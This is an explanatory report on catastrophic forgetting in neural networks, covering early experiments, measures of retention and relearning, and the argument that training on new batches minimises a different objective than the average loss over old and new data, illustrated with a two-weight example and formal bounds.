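# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks, and the mismatch between the batch objective and the true objective

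## What catastrophic forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast drop in a neural network's performance on earlier data, caused by training on later data. Suppose a network learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then trains only on twos and threes. After a little of this new training, it may misread most of the zeros and ones it used to get right. Researchers have studied the effect since the late 1980s, at first mostly under the name catastrophic interference.

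Catastrophic forgetting makes networks hard to update. Training a large network takes a lot of data and computing time, so it would be convenient to add new material by training a little longer on that material alone. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that this does not work. Further training on old and new data together also often gives disappointing results, so companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch every so often. The field of continual learning looks for a more efficient way to learn from a stream of changing data without overwriting what came before. A common explanation for forgetting is that training lowers the loss on the data currently arriving rather than the loss people want to lower.

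### Weights, losses and batches

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image of a digit, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer gives the answer, for instance a score for each of the ten digits. Most weights contribute to most answers, so the network doesn't have separate weights for each digit. This sharing allows the network to handle inputs that were absent from its training, but it also means that changing the weights for one input tends to alter the answers to others.

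The loss on an example is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the loss on a set of data is the average over its examples. Training changes the weights to lower this average. It uses the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, where each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A small enough step in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss.

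Computing the gradient over millions of examples for every step would be far too slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small handful of examples at a time, the batch, and takes the step

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L_B$ is the average loss on the batch, $\nabla L_B$ is its gradient, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

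A small batch can stand in for all the data if it is a fair sample. Data are IID ("independent and identically distributed") when every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which shuffling a dataset roughly achieves. The batch gradient is then noisy but correct on average. Data are non-IID when their distribution shifts over time, or when nearby examples in the stream resemble each other.

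This can happen in several ways, two of which can be described using notation from van de Ven and colleagues, slightly simplified here. Suppose there are several underlying tasks, and let $\pi_k(t)$ be the probability that the example arriving at time $t$ belongs to task $k$. With IID data, these probabilities never change. In the standard laboratory set-up, $\pi_k$ is 1 during the block of training on task $k$ and 0 at all other times. In slow drift, the probabilities change gradually, so one task fades out while another fades in. Most experiments use blocks because they are easy to control. However, some remedies rely on a sharp boundary between tasks to decide, for example, when to store a copy of the network, and data outside the laboratory doesn't always have such boundaries.

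Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, produces correlated data even when the task doesn't change. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) used two standard reinforcement learning simulations in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* In one, Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the network learns to predict the total reward still to come. The car follows a fixed driving rule, so the overall mix of situations stays the same, but each moment closely resembles the one before it. In most applications, the rule for choosing actions improves during training, so the mix of situations shifts too.

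Data can also be non-IID across machines. In federated learning, each hospital or phone keeps its own data, trains a copy of a shared network on it, and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them. Between averages, each copy trains only on local data and can forget what the network learned from the other hospitals or phones.

### The first demonstrations

Researchers who worked with these networks expected new training to disturb old learning, but they did not know how badly. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the damage might be mild, because the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one.

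The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989, in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* ("connectionist" was the usual word for neural networks in psychology). They trained a network to add single digits. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and a pattern of active units represented each digit. The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, 2+1 to 2+9 and 1+2 to 9+2. After one pass through the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 57%. The score was 30% after two passes, 1% after ten and zero after fifteen. Early in the new training, the network also got much worse at 1+2 and 2+1, even though they were in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen tried different numbers of hidden units, different learning rates, extra training on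 the old material and freezing some of the weights, but none of it helped enough.

The same kind of network learned all the addition problems when it was trained on them in random order, with every problem available throughout. So the network had enough capacity to learn them all, and the difference in results came from the order of the data.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network with the same settings and got the same collapse. They removed the overlap between the sets, leaving 16 sums in each. Averaged over five runs, the network got 8.6 of the 16 ones right after one pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five passes. Cutting the hidden units from 50 to 25 or 13 changed little. They objected to the training schedule, because no child learns all the ones, then all the twos, and never meets a one again.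 So they also trained a network in five overlapping stages, bringing in new sums while phasing out old ones, and it still got 91% of the ones right 35 passes after it had last trained on them. The collapse therefore depended on training in strict blocks rather than on sequential learning as such.

Roger Ratcliff, who studied human memory, tested neural networks on recognition in *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990). In a recognition experiment, people go through a list of items once and later say which items were on it. Ratcliff's networks learned to reproduce their input at their output through a narrower middle layer, and an item counted as familiar if the network reproduced it well. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. The difference in familiarity between studied and unstudied items also shrank, or rose and fell, as learning went on,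 whereas people get better at telling old items from new ones the longer they study.

The measured severity of forgetting depended a good deal on details of the network. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, ran a similar list test with ordinary training and found much less forgetting than Ratcliff had. Kortge attributed the difference to larger starting weights and to units that could take negative as well as positive values. Larger networks forgot even less, as long as the items were unrelated random patterns. When all the items were distorted copies of a single pattern, networks given ordinary training again forgot heavily, and making them larger did not help.

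Interest faded in the 2000s and came back with deep learning. Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues revived the subject in 2013 with a small experiment, one network per condition on one pair of tasks. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, followed with the first broad test on modern networks. They used three pairs of tasks:

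- the MNIST handwritten digits, then the same digits with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order;
- judging whether Amazon reviews of one kind of product were favourable, then doing the same for another kind;
- Amazon reviews and MNIST digits, which have nothing to do with each other.

For each pair of tasks, Goodfellow and colleagues combined four types of unit with two training methods, plain SGD and dropout, and tried 25 random settings of each combination. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at every step, so that no unit depends too heavily on any other. On every pair, dropout gave better results on the new task, on the old task, and at every compromise between the two. The best type of unit varied from pair to pair. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that dropout helps because it makes larger networks worth using, and on the first two pairs the best dropout networks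 were never smaller than the best networks trained with plain SGD. On the unrelated pair, however, they were usually smaller and still forgot less, and the paper does not explain why.

The results somewhat understate how much the networks forget. For each level of error on the new task, the published curves give the lowest error on the old task that any of the 25 networks reached at any point in the new training. Selecting these results requires measuring error on both tasks. A network trained on the new task without monitoring the old task could end up with far higher error on it.

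Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that forgetting is not unique to neural networks. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, has a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. If that loss has a single lowest point, training on a second task ends there regardless of where it started, so the classifier gets first-task examples right only by luck. From this perspective, perhaps retention, rather than forgetting, is what needs explaining in neural networks.

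### Measures of forgetting

The simplest measure compares a network with its own past. Let $a_{k,t}$ be the accuracy on task $k$ once training on task $t$ has finished. Forgetting on task $k$ is the accuracy just after learning it minus the accuracy now:

$$F_k(t) = a_{k,k} - a_{k,t}.$$

If a network scores 98% on zeros and ones just after learning them and 61% after four more tasks, its forgetting is 98 − 61 = 37 points. Negative forgetting means that later training improved performance on the old task, which researchers call positive backward transfer. Forgetting can also be measured by loss, as $L_k(\theta_t) - L_k(\theta_k)$, where $L_k$ is the loss on task $k$ and $\theta_t$ is the weights after task $t$. The current value comes first because a higher loss is worse.

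Accuracy and loss do not always change together. Accuracy stays the same as long as the right answer still has the highest score, but the loss rises as its lead over the other answers shrinks. Once most answers are wrong, accuracy can't fall much further, while the loss can keep rising. In Hetherington and Seidenberg's replication, the error on the ones rose nearly twentyfold in the first pass through the twos, while the number of correct answers roughly halved.

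A plain average over all tasks hides forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of two networks that both average 50% over two tasks. One scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, because it has forgotten the first task completely. The other has the reverse scores, because it has not learned the second task.

Retention measures how much performance on a task remains after later training, while relearning speed measures how much faster the network masters the task the second time than the first. Hetherington and Seidenberg brought the idea of relearning speed to neural networks from Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century memory research. They retrained a network that had forgotten the ones, mixing them with "threes" that it had never seen. Its score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% within three passes and reached 97.5% after five, but over those five passes it did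 about as well on the threes. An advantage for the ones appeared only when Hetherington and Seidenberg compared the two sets over the first 25 passes. They also checked that the two sets were equally easy for an untrained network to learn. Quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that a network has kept something from earlier training unless it is compared with learning a new task of equal difficulty.

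The same methods can rank in opposite orders on retention and relearning. Ashley and colleagues compared plain SGD with three popular variants by training networks on two classes of images, then on two others, then on the first pair again and the second pair again. They moved on each time the running accuracy had held at 90% for five steps in a row. On MNIST digits, RMSProp, which rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients, retained far more of the first task than the other three, but plain SGD was clearly best at relearning. On Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothes, accuracy on the first task fell below 0.1% for all four, so only relearning distinguished them. Ashley's earlier thesis, *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), found that a plain network severely forgot digits but learned them faster the second time.

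Retention and relearning can give conflicting results because retention depends on the network's current answers, while relearning depends on how many steps a given optimizer needs to get from the current weights to good ones. If later training has only raised the scores for the new classes by a fixed amount on every input, the network can be wrong on every old example and yet need only a small correction, lowering those scores again, to be right on all of them. Another network may keep half its old answers and need long training to recover the rest. Ashley and colleagues measured relearning as the length of the first phase divided by the length of the third, so a method that was slow the first time has more room to look good. They recommend reporting both measures, which seems the least a study should do if it claims to reduce forgetting.

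Neither measure works on a stream like Mountain Car's, which has no first task to go back to. There one can measure interference directly, one example at a time. Take an example $a$, make a single update on another example $b$, and record the change in the loss on $a$:

$$\ell(\theta_{t+1}; a) - \ell(\theta_t; a).$$

A positive number means that learning $b$ hurt performance on $a$, and a negative number means that it helped. Averaging over many pairs gives a figure for the whole network at any point in training. Activation overlap, the extent to which two inputs activate the same hidden units, is another possible measure, but Ashley and colleagues advise against relying on it alone.

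### Three versions of one digit problem

Forgetting also depends on what the network must do at test time. The standard illustration is Split MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks: zeros and ones, then twos and threes, and so on up to eights and nines. The network trains on the tasks in order and is then tested on an image of a seven.

In task-incremental learning, the network receives both the image and its task. For an image from the six-and-seven task, it only has to choose between those two digits. In domain-incremental learning, the network is not given the task, but the question is the same for every task (is this digit even or odd?). In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all ten digits without being given the task.

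These versions differ greatly in difficulty. Random guessing scores 50% in the first two and 10% in the last. Task-incremental learning even has a trivial solution, which is to train a separate network for each task and switch to the right one at test time. Nothing is forgotten this way, so the interesting problem is how to perform better with less memory by using what the tasks have in common.

Class-incremental learning is the hardest version because the network must separate classes that never appeared together. Zeros and eights arrive in different blocks, so no batch contains both, and no training step lowers the loss by telling them apart. Van de Ven and colleagues split the problem into two parts, choosing within a task and identifying which task an image belongs to, and report that the second usually causes the most trouble. Training on the last block adds to the difficulty. While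 the network trains on eights and nines, it can easily lower the loss by raising those two scores for every input, because the right answer is always one or the other. It then classifies a zero as an eight or a nine. In the task-incremental version, the same network might still classify the zero correctly, because the test compares only the scores for zero and one. A forgetting figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

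"Task-based" and "task-incremental" are easy to confuse. "Task-based" means that the training data come in blocks with clear boundaries, while "task-incremental" means that the network is given the identity of the task at test time. Any of the three versions can occur with data that come in blocks or drift gradually.

### Loss of plasticity, overfitting and human forgetting

Forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by learning later ones. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after it has trained on many others. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed in 2023 that this decline can be substantial. In the notation above, forgetting means that $a_{k,t}$ falls as $t$ grows with $k$ fixed. Loss of plasticity affects $a_{k,k}$, the score on each task just after learning it, which becomes lower on later tasks than a fresh network's score would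 be. A network can have both problems, and reducing one may worsen the other. For example, freezing every weight prevents further forgetting but also prevents further learning. This trade-off is called the stability-plasticity dilemma.

Forgetting also differs from overfitting. An overfitted network does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same kind, even if the task never changes. A network that has forgotten fails on the old training examples themselves. McCloskey and Cohen tested their network on the same sums it had learned perfectly in training, so overfitting cannot explain their result.

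People also forget, but usually gradually. McCloskey and Cohen based a second simulation on a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers still remembered about half of the old pairs after an amount of new learning that made the network forget almost all of them. The word "catastrophic" originally referred to this contrast.

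The contrast between neural networks and people has limits. Hetherington and Seidenberg objected that people outside the laboratory rarely learn in strict blocks, and human memory is not always robust. In the experiments in *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, people learned to move under changed physical conditions. Later practice undid earlier learning in some circumstances but seemed not to in others, which is a sign, according to the paper, that motor learning can consolidate.

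## The argument that the batch objective and the true objective differ

The objective-mismatch account, as this report uses the term, is the view that forgetting happens because training on new data minimises the wrong function. In model-based reinforcement learning, "objective mismatch" means something unrelated. The account comes from no single paper, and its versions differ in how much they prove, but they all use the same mathematics about batch gradients.

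### What a batch gradient estimates

Suppose a network should handle $N$ examples, old and new, and let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be its loss on example $i$. The true objective is the average loss over all of them:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta).$$

A batch contains only a few of these examples. If each place in the batch goes to example $i$ with probability $p_i$, then the expected batch gradient, meaning the average over all the batches that could have come up, is

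$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla L_B(\theta)] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

With IID data, every example has the same chance of being drawn, so $p_i = 1/N$ and the sum equals $\nabla L(\theta)$. SGD can therefore lower the true objective without computing it.

Now suppose the data arrive in blocks. While a network trains on the eights and nines of Split MNIST, $p_i$ is zero for every image of the other eight digits. Their terms drop out of the sum, so the expected batch gradient is the gradient of the average loss on eights and nines. In general, the expected batch gradient is the gradient of $\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$, which is the batch objective. SGD descends this function correctly, but it is a different function from $L$.

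Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, give this derivation and call the missing terms "the key issue" behind catastrophic forgetting. A survey, *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks* (2024), makes the same point with two classes of data, fed to the network either shuffled or one class after the other. It adds that learning from the unshuffled stream does not meet the assumptions behind SGD, which is true of the stream as a whole but not of each block. In the standard theoretical set-up, which *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) also adopts, every update picks an example uniformly at random from the current task's dataset, so the batch gradient within a block is an unbiased estimate of the gradient for that task.

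Splitting the true objective into two parts makes it clear what is missing. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the average loss on the $n_{\text{old}}$ earlier examples and $L_{\text{new}}$ the average loss on the $n_{\text{new}}$ examples now arriving. Then

$$\nabla L = \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{N}\nabla L_{\text{old}} + \frac{n_{\text{new}}}{N}\nabla L_{\text{new}},$$

and training on the new block supplies only the second term. If the network has fully learned the old data, $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, so at the very first step almost nothing is missing. The batch gradient and the true gradient point the same way. They come apart only once the weights have moved far enough for the old loss to start sloping.

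When a stream is correlated but its overall distribution doesn't shift, as in Mountain Car, the batches over a short stretch come from similar situations. Their errors point in the same direction for a while instead of cancelling, and the damage depends on how long such stretches last.

### Five premises

The derivation shows that two functions differ. To get from there to forgetting takes a longer argument, which has five premises:

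1. The goal is a low average loss on old and new data together.
2. Each update depends only on the current data.
3. When the data are non-IID, the current data do not represent the whole.
4. So nothing in training opposes a rise in the old loss.
5. Some updates that lower the new loss raise the old one.

Most published versions state only some of these. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) concentrates on the second and third. It says that standard optimizers produce gradients that are "purely a function of the current minibatch", or of a short running average of batches, which is desirable with IID data but not when the distribution shifts. It offers this as "one probable reason" for forgetting. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) states more firmly that plain training on the current task results in catastrophic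 forgetting, with the weights optimised for that task at the expense of earlier ones. A comment in an online forum discussion about AI is blunter still, concluding that catastrophic forgetting happens because a model minimising its loss on dataset Y "has no incentive to care about loss on dataset X".

That "hence" leaves out the fifth premise. The premises also differ in kind. The first is a choice of goal, and people can argue about whether it is a good one, but no measurement of the network will settle that.

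The second premise is true by definition for plain SGD, but it applies only to the loss function. The update as a whole still depends on the old data, because SGD computes the batch gradient at the current weights, which the old data helped to shape. Replay makes the premise false by design, because it mixes old examples into the new batches.

The third is true almost by definition when the distribution shifts, but outside the laboratory someone has to check whether a particular stream shifts.

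The fourth claim follows from the second and third if it means only that the batch objective has no term for the old loss. That does not mean nothing limits the rise in the old loss. Training slows down as the network learns the new data, and a weight with no effect on the new loss has a gradient of zero, so it does not change. Nobody designed these limits to keep the old loss low, but they may do so.

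Only the fifth premise involves any harm, and it is empirical. How often an update for new data worsens performance on old data depends on the network and the data, particularly on how much the gradients for the old and new data overlap. The size of the harm doesn't follow from the premises either. Hinton and colleagues' early guess that it would be mild is consistent with all five, and only experiments like McCloskey and Cohen's could provide evidence against it.

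The account also depends on the network being able to do well on everything at once. Otherwise some loss of old performance would be unavoidable, and the choice of objective would only affect where it occurred. Farajtabar and colleagues tested this with five pixel-scrambled versions of the MNIST digits. A small network trained on the five in turn finished with 60.6% accuracy on the first and 92.4% on the last. When its batches also included all the earlier versions, the same network finished with 93.2% on the first and 88.4% on the last, so it clearly had the capacity to learn all five. Its score on the last version was probably lower because its batches were no larger but had to cover every version.

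### Two weights and two tasks

A network with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, illustrates the argument. Let the old loss be $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$, which is zero when $w_1 = 1$, for any $w_2$. The network has learned the old task, and its weights are $(1, 0)$. The new loss is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)^2$, which is zero when $w_2 = -w_1$. The point $(1,-1)$ solves both tasks.

The gradient of the new loss has the same entry, $w_1+w_2$, for both weights. Each step therefore lowers both by the same amount until they cancel, which happens at $(0.5, -0.5)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the run goes like this:

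| Steps on the new loss | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | New loss | Old loss | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.756 | −0.244 | 0.131 | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| 7 | 0.605 | −0.395 | 0.022 | 0.078 | 0.050 |
| In the limit | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

The network ends with an old loss of 0.125, although it could have solved both tasks perfectly. The new loss is the same at $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(1,-1)$. Gradient descent reaches the first because it is nearer to the starting point.

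If the true objective is the plain average of the two losses, shown in the last column, then training on the new loss alone lowers it for about seven steps, from 0.25 to 0.05, even though the old loss rises the whole time. After that, the new loss can't fall much further and the old loss keeps rising, so the average goes up again. A rise in the old loss therefore doesn't by itself mean that training has made things worse overall.

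Descent on the sum of the two losses, with the same learning rate, takes the same first step, because the old loss has zero gradient at $(1,0)$. At the second step, the old loss contributes a gradient of −0.1 for $w_1$, so $w_1$ drops to 0.83 rather than 0.82. This pull gets stronger as $w_1$ moves further from 1. It eventually brings $w_1$ back, and training ends at $(1,-1)$. The old loss rises temporarily along the way, which resembles the "stability gap" seen in continual learning.

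A mismatch between the objectives is not enough to cause forgetting. If the new loss is instead $\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2$, its gradient with respect to $w_1$ is zero, so training moves from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and the old loss stays at zero. The batch objective still omits the old loss, so the first four premises hold, but the fifth is false and the network forgets nothing.

If the new loss is $\tfrac12 w_1^2$, the tasks conflict, since the old one requires $w_1=1$ and the new one requires $w_1=0$. Training on the new loss ends at $(0,0)$, where the old loss is 0.5. Joint training can't solve both tasks either. If the true objective weights the old loss by $\alpha$ and the new loss by $1-\alpha$, its minimum is at $w_1=\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the loss is 0.125 on each task. With $\alpha=0.9$, the loss is 0.005 on the old task and 0.405 on the new one. The mathematics doesn't determine which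 $\alpha$ is right.

Retraining on old data also has different effects for compatible and contradictory tasks. In the first version of the example, suppose the network relearns the old task fully and then the new one. It goes from $(0.5,-0.5)$ to $(1,-0.5)$ and then to $(0.75,-0.75)$, where the old loss is 0.031. Each further round divides the old loss by four, so the network approaches $(1,-1)$ without mixing the two tasks in a batch. With contradictory tasks, it would keep alternating between 1 and 0.

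This gradual recovery occurs in linear models generally. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) recounts earlier proofs that, for these models, repeating the tasks in a cycle or in random order removes forgetting in the limit. The guarantee fails outside linear models, and the paper constructs a case with two tasks and four weights in which training never reaches a setting that satisfies both tasks. Leaving out the old tasks' loss can therefore keep some models from ever satisfying every task, even when all the tasks keep returning.

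### Formal versions

Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Global Continual Learning*, state the mismatch as a problem of approximation. Their true objective after $t$ tasks, which they call the multi-task loss, is the average of the losses on all of them:

$$L^{\text{MT}}_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{t}\big(L_1(\theta) + \dots + L_t(\theta)\big).$$

A continual learning method can't compute $L^{\text{MT}}_t$, because it has access only to the current task's data and whatever it has kept in memory. From these it has to build a function to minimise that stays close to $L^{\text{MT}}_t$. The paper assumes that the method replaces each old loss with a separate approximation, and it sorts existing methods by the kind of approximation they use.

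On this view, plain SGD is the crudest method because it replaces every old loss with a constant, whose gradient is zero, so the old losses don't affect the update. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) describes replay and penalty methods in similar terms, as ways of adding a proxy for the old loss to the new one.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also work out how much the network forgets if the old loss is roughly bowl-shaped near its minimum. If training on the second task changes the weights by $\Delta$, the old loss rises by about

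$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, a table of numbers describing how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. At a minimum this quantity can't be negative. A network that has fully learned the old task can therefore only stay level or get worse on it, as long as the weights remain nearby. It stays level if the weights move in directions where the old loss is flat. In the two-weight example, the old loss has a curvature of 1 along $w_1$ and 0 along $w_2$. The change of $(-0.5,-0.5)$ costs $\tfrac12 \times 0.5^2 = 0.125$, all of it from $w_1$. If only $w_2$ had been free to move, training would have ended at $(1,-1)$ and cost nothing.

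Neither version tracks the old loss from one update to the next. Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Continual Learning with Adaptive Methods*, do. They split the total loss into old and new parts and assume that the gradient can't change too abruptly, with a constant $K$ limiting how fast it changes as the weights move. For plain training on new batches, their inequality reduces to

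$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{t+1}) \le L_{\text{old}}(\theta_t) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_B + \frac{K\eta^2}{2}\,\|\nabla L_B\|^2.$$

The dot product in the middle multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. It is positive when the gradients on the old and new data point in similar directions, in which case the step tends to lower the old loss, and negative when they point in opposing ones. The last term is never negative and accounts for the increase in the old loss that a long step can cause, because that loss may curve upwards along the way.

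Both effects appear in the two-weight example, where $K=1$ for the old loss. At the first step the old gradient is zero, so the dot product is zero and the old loss's entire rise of 0.005 comes from curvature. This is within the bound of 0.01. At the second step the old gradient is $(-0.1, 0)$ and the new one is $(0.8, 0.8)$. The gradients now conflict, with a dot product of $-0.08$, and the old loss rises by a further 0.011.

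Han and colleagues study networks that also replay stored old examples, with a learning rate $\alpha_t$ for the stored examples and $\beta_t$ for the new ones. They collect the effects of the new data on the old loss into a single quantity, the forgetting term:

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{K\beta_t^2}{2}\|\nabla L_B\|^2 - \beta_t(1-\alpha_t K)\,\nabla L_M\cdot\nabla L_B,$$

where $L_M$ is the loss on a batch of stored examples. A second term covers the error from using a small memory in place of all the old data. It averages out to zero over random choices of what to store, though it need not do so in any single run.

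Ordinary SGD theory can bound the size of the gradient by a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Here the bound also adds the forgetting terms from all $T$ steps to that constant. It still shrinks at the usual rate if the new data always have a smaller learning rate than the stored data. Otherwise, it may grow like $\sqrt{T}$. *On the Convergence of Continual Federated Learning Using Incrementally Aggregated Gradients* (2024) finds a similar term when the data are split between machines, and this term accumulates each time the server updates the shared network.

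Han and colleagues present the accumulating term as the reason catastrophic forgetting occurs. This seems too strong, because a bound that fails to shrink permits forgetting but doesn't show that it happens. The bound also applies to the best step of the run rather than the last, and if the network starts at a minimum of the old loss, the gradient of that loss is already zero before the new training begins. The single-step inequality is more useful because it makes the fifth premise measurable.

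### Who decides what the true objective is?

The formal versions all assume that the true objective covers the old data, but they differ on how much the old data should count. Han and colleagues weight old and new data by the number of examples, while Lanzillotta and colleagues weight each task equally. If the contradictory two-weight tasks have 900 old examples and 100 new ones, the first rule gives $w_1 = 0.9$ and the second gives $w_1 = 0.5$. Verwimp and colleagues assume that the test data are fixed in advance and cover everything the network has trained on. These are all reasonable conventions. *Local vs Global Continual Learning* says that other objectives are possible, and that it uses the multi-task loss because most earlier work did.

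A more serious objection is that old data may no longer deserve any weight. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a system that predicts electricity prices. Recent prices may predict tomorrow's better than old ones do, so each month the operator trains a new network on the previous twelve months of data and discards the old network. By the usual measures, this system deliberately forgets everything older than a year. Kumar and colleagues think the system could be improved, because the monthly restart wastes earlier computation and rules out skills that take longer than a year to learn. But they don't count the loss of old prices as a failure in itself. They propose to judge a system by its average reward over an unlimited future, given its computing power. By that standard, forgetting information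 that never becomes relevant again "is not 'catastrophic.'"

In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue that minimising the average loss over all past tasks amounts to predicting that future tasks will come from the same distribution. To test when this prediction is useful, they compared two learners. The joint learner trained on a mixture of all the tasks so far. The independent learner started from fresh weights at each new task and trained on that task alone. Both made the same number of updates with the same batch size, and each was scored on its performance on the current task, averaged over all of training.

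Which learner did better depended on the benchmark. On CLEAR, a set of photographs in ten classes whose appearance changes gradually between 2004 and 2014, the joint learner averaged 68.1% accuracy and the independent learner 46.5%. On a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, the joint learner did slightly worse, at 43.0% against 47.0%. On ten robot-arm tasks, the joint learner succeeded 27.4% of the time and the independent learner 51.4%, though both figures varied a great deal.

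Two opposing effects produce this pattern. Old data give the joint learner a head start, which matters less the longer a task lasts. They may also pull it towards a compromise, which adds to its loss at every step. Dividing the total loss avoided through the head start by the loss the compromise adds per step gives the task length at which the two learners do equally well. If the head start reduces total loss by 60 units and the compromise adds 0.02 per step, old data help on tasks shorter than 3,000 steps and hurt on longer ones. On CLEAR, where the compromise added almost no loss, the joint learner's lead shrank from 21.6 points with 3,000 steps per task to 10 points with 12,000.

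One option between keeping every task and keeping none is to keep a window of recent tasks. In a simulation where the best weights drifted at random, the best window covered the last 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, the last 17 when each lasted ten steps, and only the current task when each lasted 1,000 steps. So the right objective may depend on how the world changes and how fast the network learns.

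These experiments don't show that forgetting is harmless. Their score excludes performance on old tasks while a network is learning a new one, so the independent learner can lose all its earlier skills without penalty. The limit on computing power also matters, because the joint learner had to use part of every batch for old tasks. According to the paper, a system with unlimited computing power could keep its old knowledge and still adapt, and joint training remains the right standard where memory matters for its own sake.

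The best reply for the objective-mismatch account treats its first premise as a condition. If the network should still do well on old data, then training on new data alone minimises the wrong function. But if only future data matter and they will resemble the new data, the batch objective is already the true one. In that case, the network at $w_1=0$ in the contradictory example has correctly adapted to the change in the data, though the same weights would be a fault if it still had to do well on the old data. This reply weakens the account only slightly, since most people who complain about forgetting do want the old abilities back. However, it means that a drop in accuracy on old data is not evidence of a fault until we know what the network is for.

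In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting without reference to a goal, as a loss of consistency in the learner's own predictions. They point out that a learner can lose knowledge without any immediate drop in its scores, and can change its beliefs for good reasons without forgetting anything. Roughly, a learner has nothing new to learn from data that match what it already predicts, so if an update on such data shifts its predictions, it has lost something. By this measure, they find forgetting in every deep learning setting they tried, with a sharp increase at the boundary between tasks.

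This is compatible with the goal-relative view as long as the two address different questions. Sanati and colleagues ask whether the network has lost information, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants from it. People's goals matter only in judging whether that loss is a fault. Sanati and colleagues also note that forgetting occurs even with IID data, which points to a limit of the objective-mismatch account. With IID data the expected batch gradient is exactly right, so any forgetting must come from the difference between single batches and the average, or from how gradient updates change the network's answers.

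## When training on new data damages old learning

The batch objective doesn't penalize a rise in the old loss, but that alone doesn't explain why the rise is often so large. A network with millions of weights can lower the new loss in many ways, some of which might barely change its old answers. How much the network forgets depends on which of these ways gradient descent takes, and therefore on how far the new updates move the weights in directions that raise the old loss.

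### The cost of one update

Suppose an update changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The old loss then changes by approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx g_{\text{old}}\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,$$

where $g_{\text{old}}$ is the gradient of the old loss and $H$ is its Hessian. The Hessian has one row and one column per weight. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$th entry of the gradient changes as weight $j$ increases. An SGD step on new data has $\Delta = -\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, so the first term becomes $-\eta\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$, which contains the same dot product as the single-step inequality described earlier.

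In the two-weight example, $H$ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The first step's rise of 0.005 came entirely from curvature. At the second step, the first term gives 0.008 and the second term gives 0.0032, which add up to the actual rise of 0.0112.

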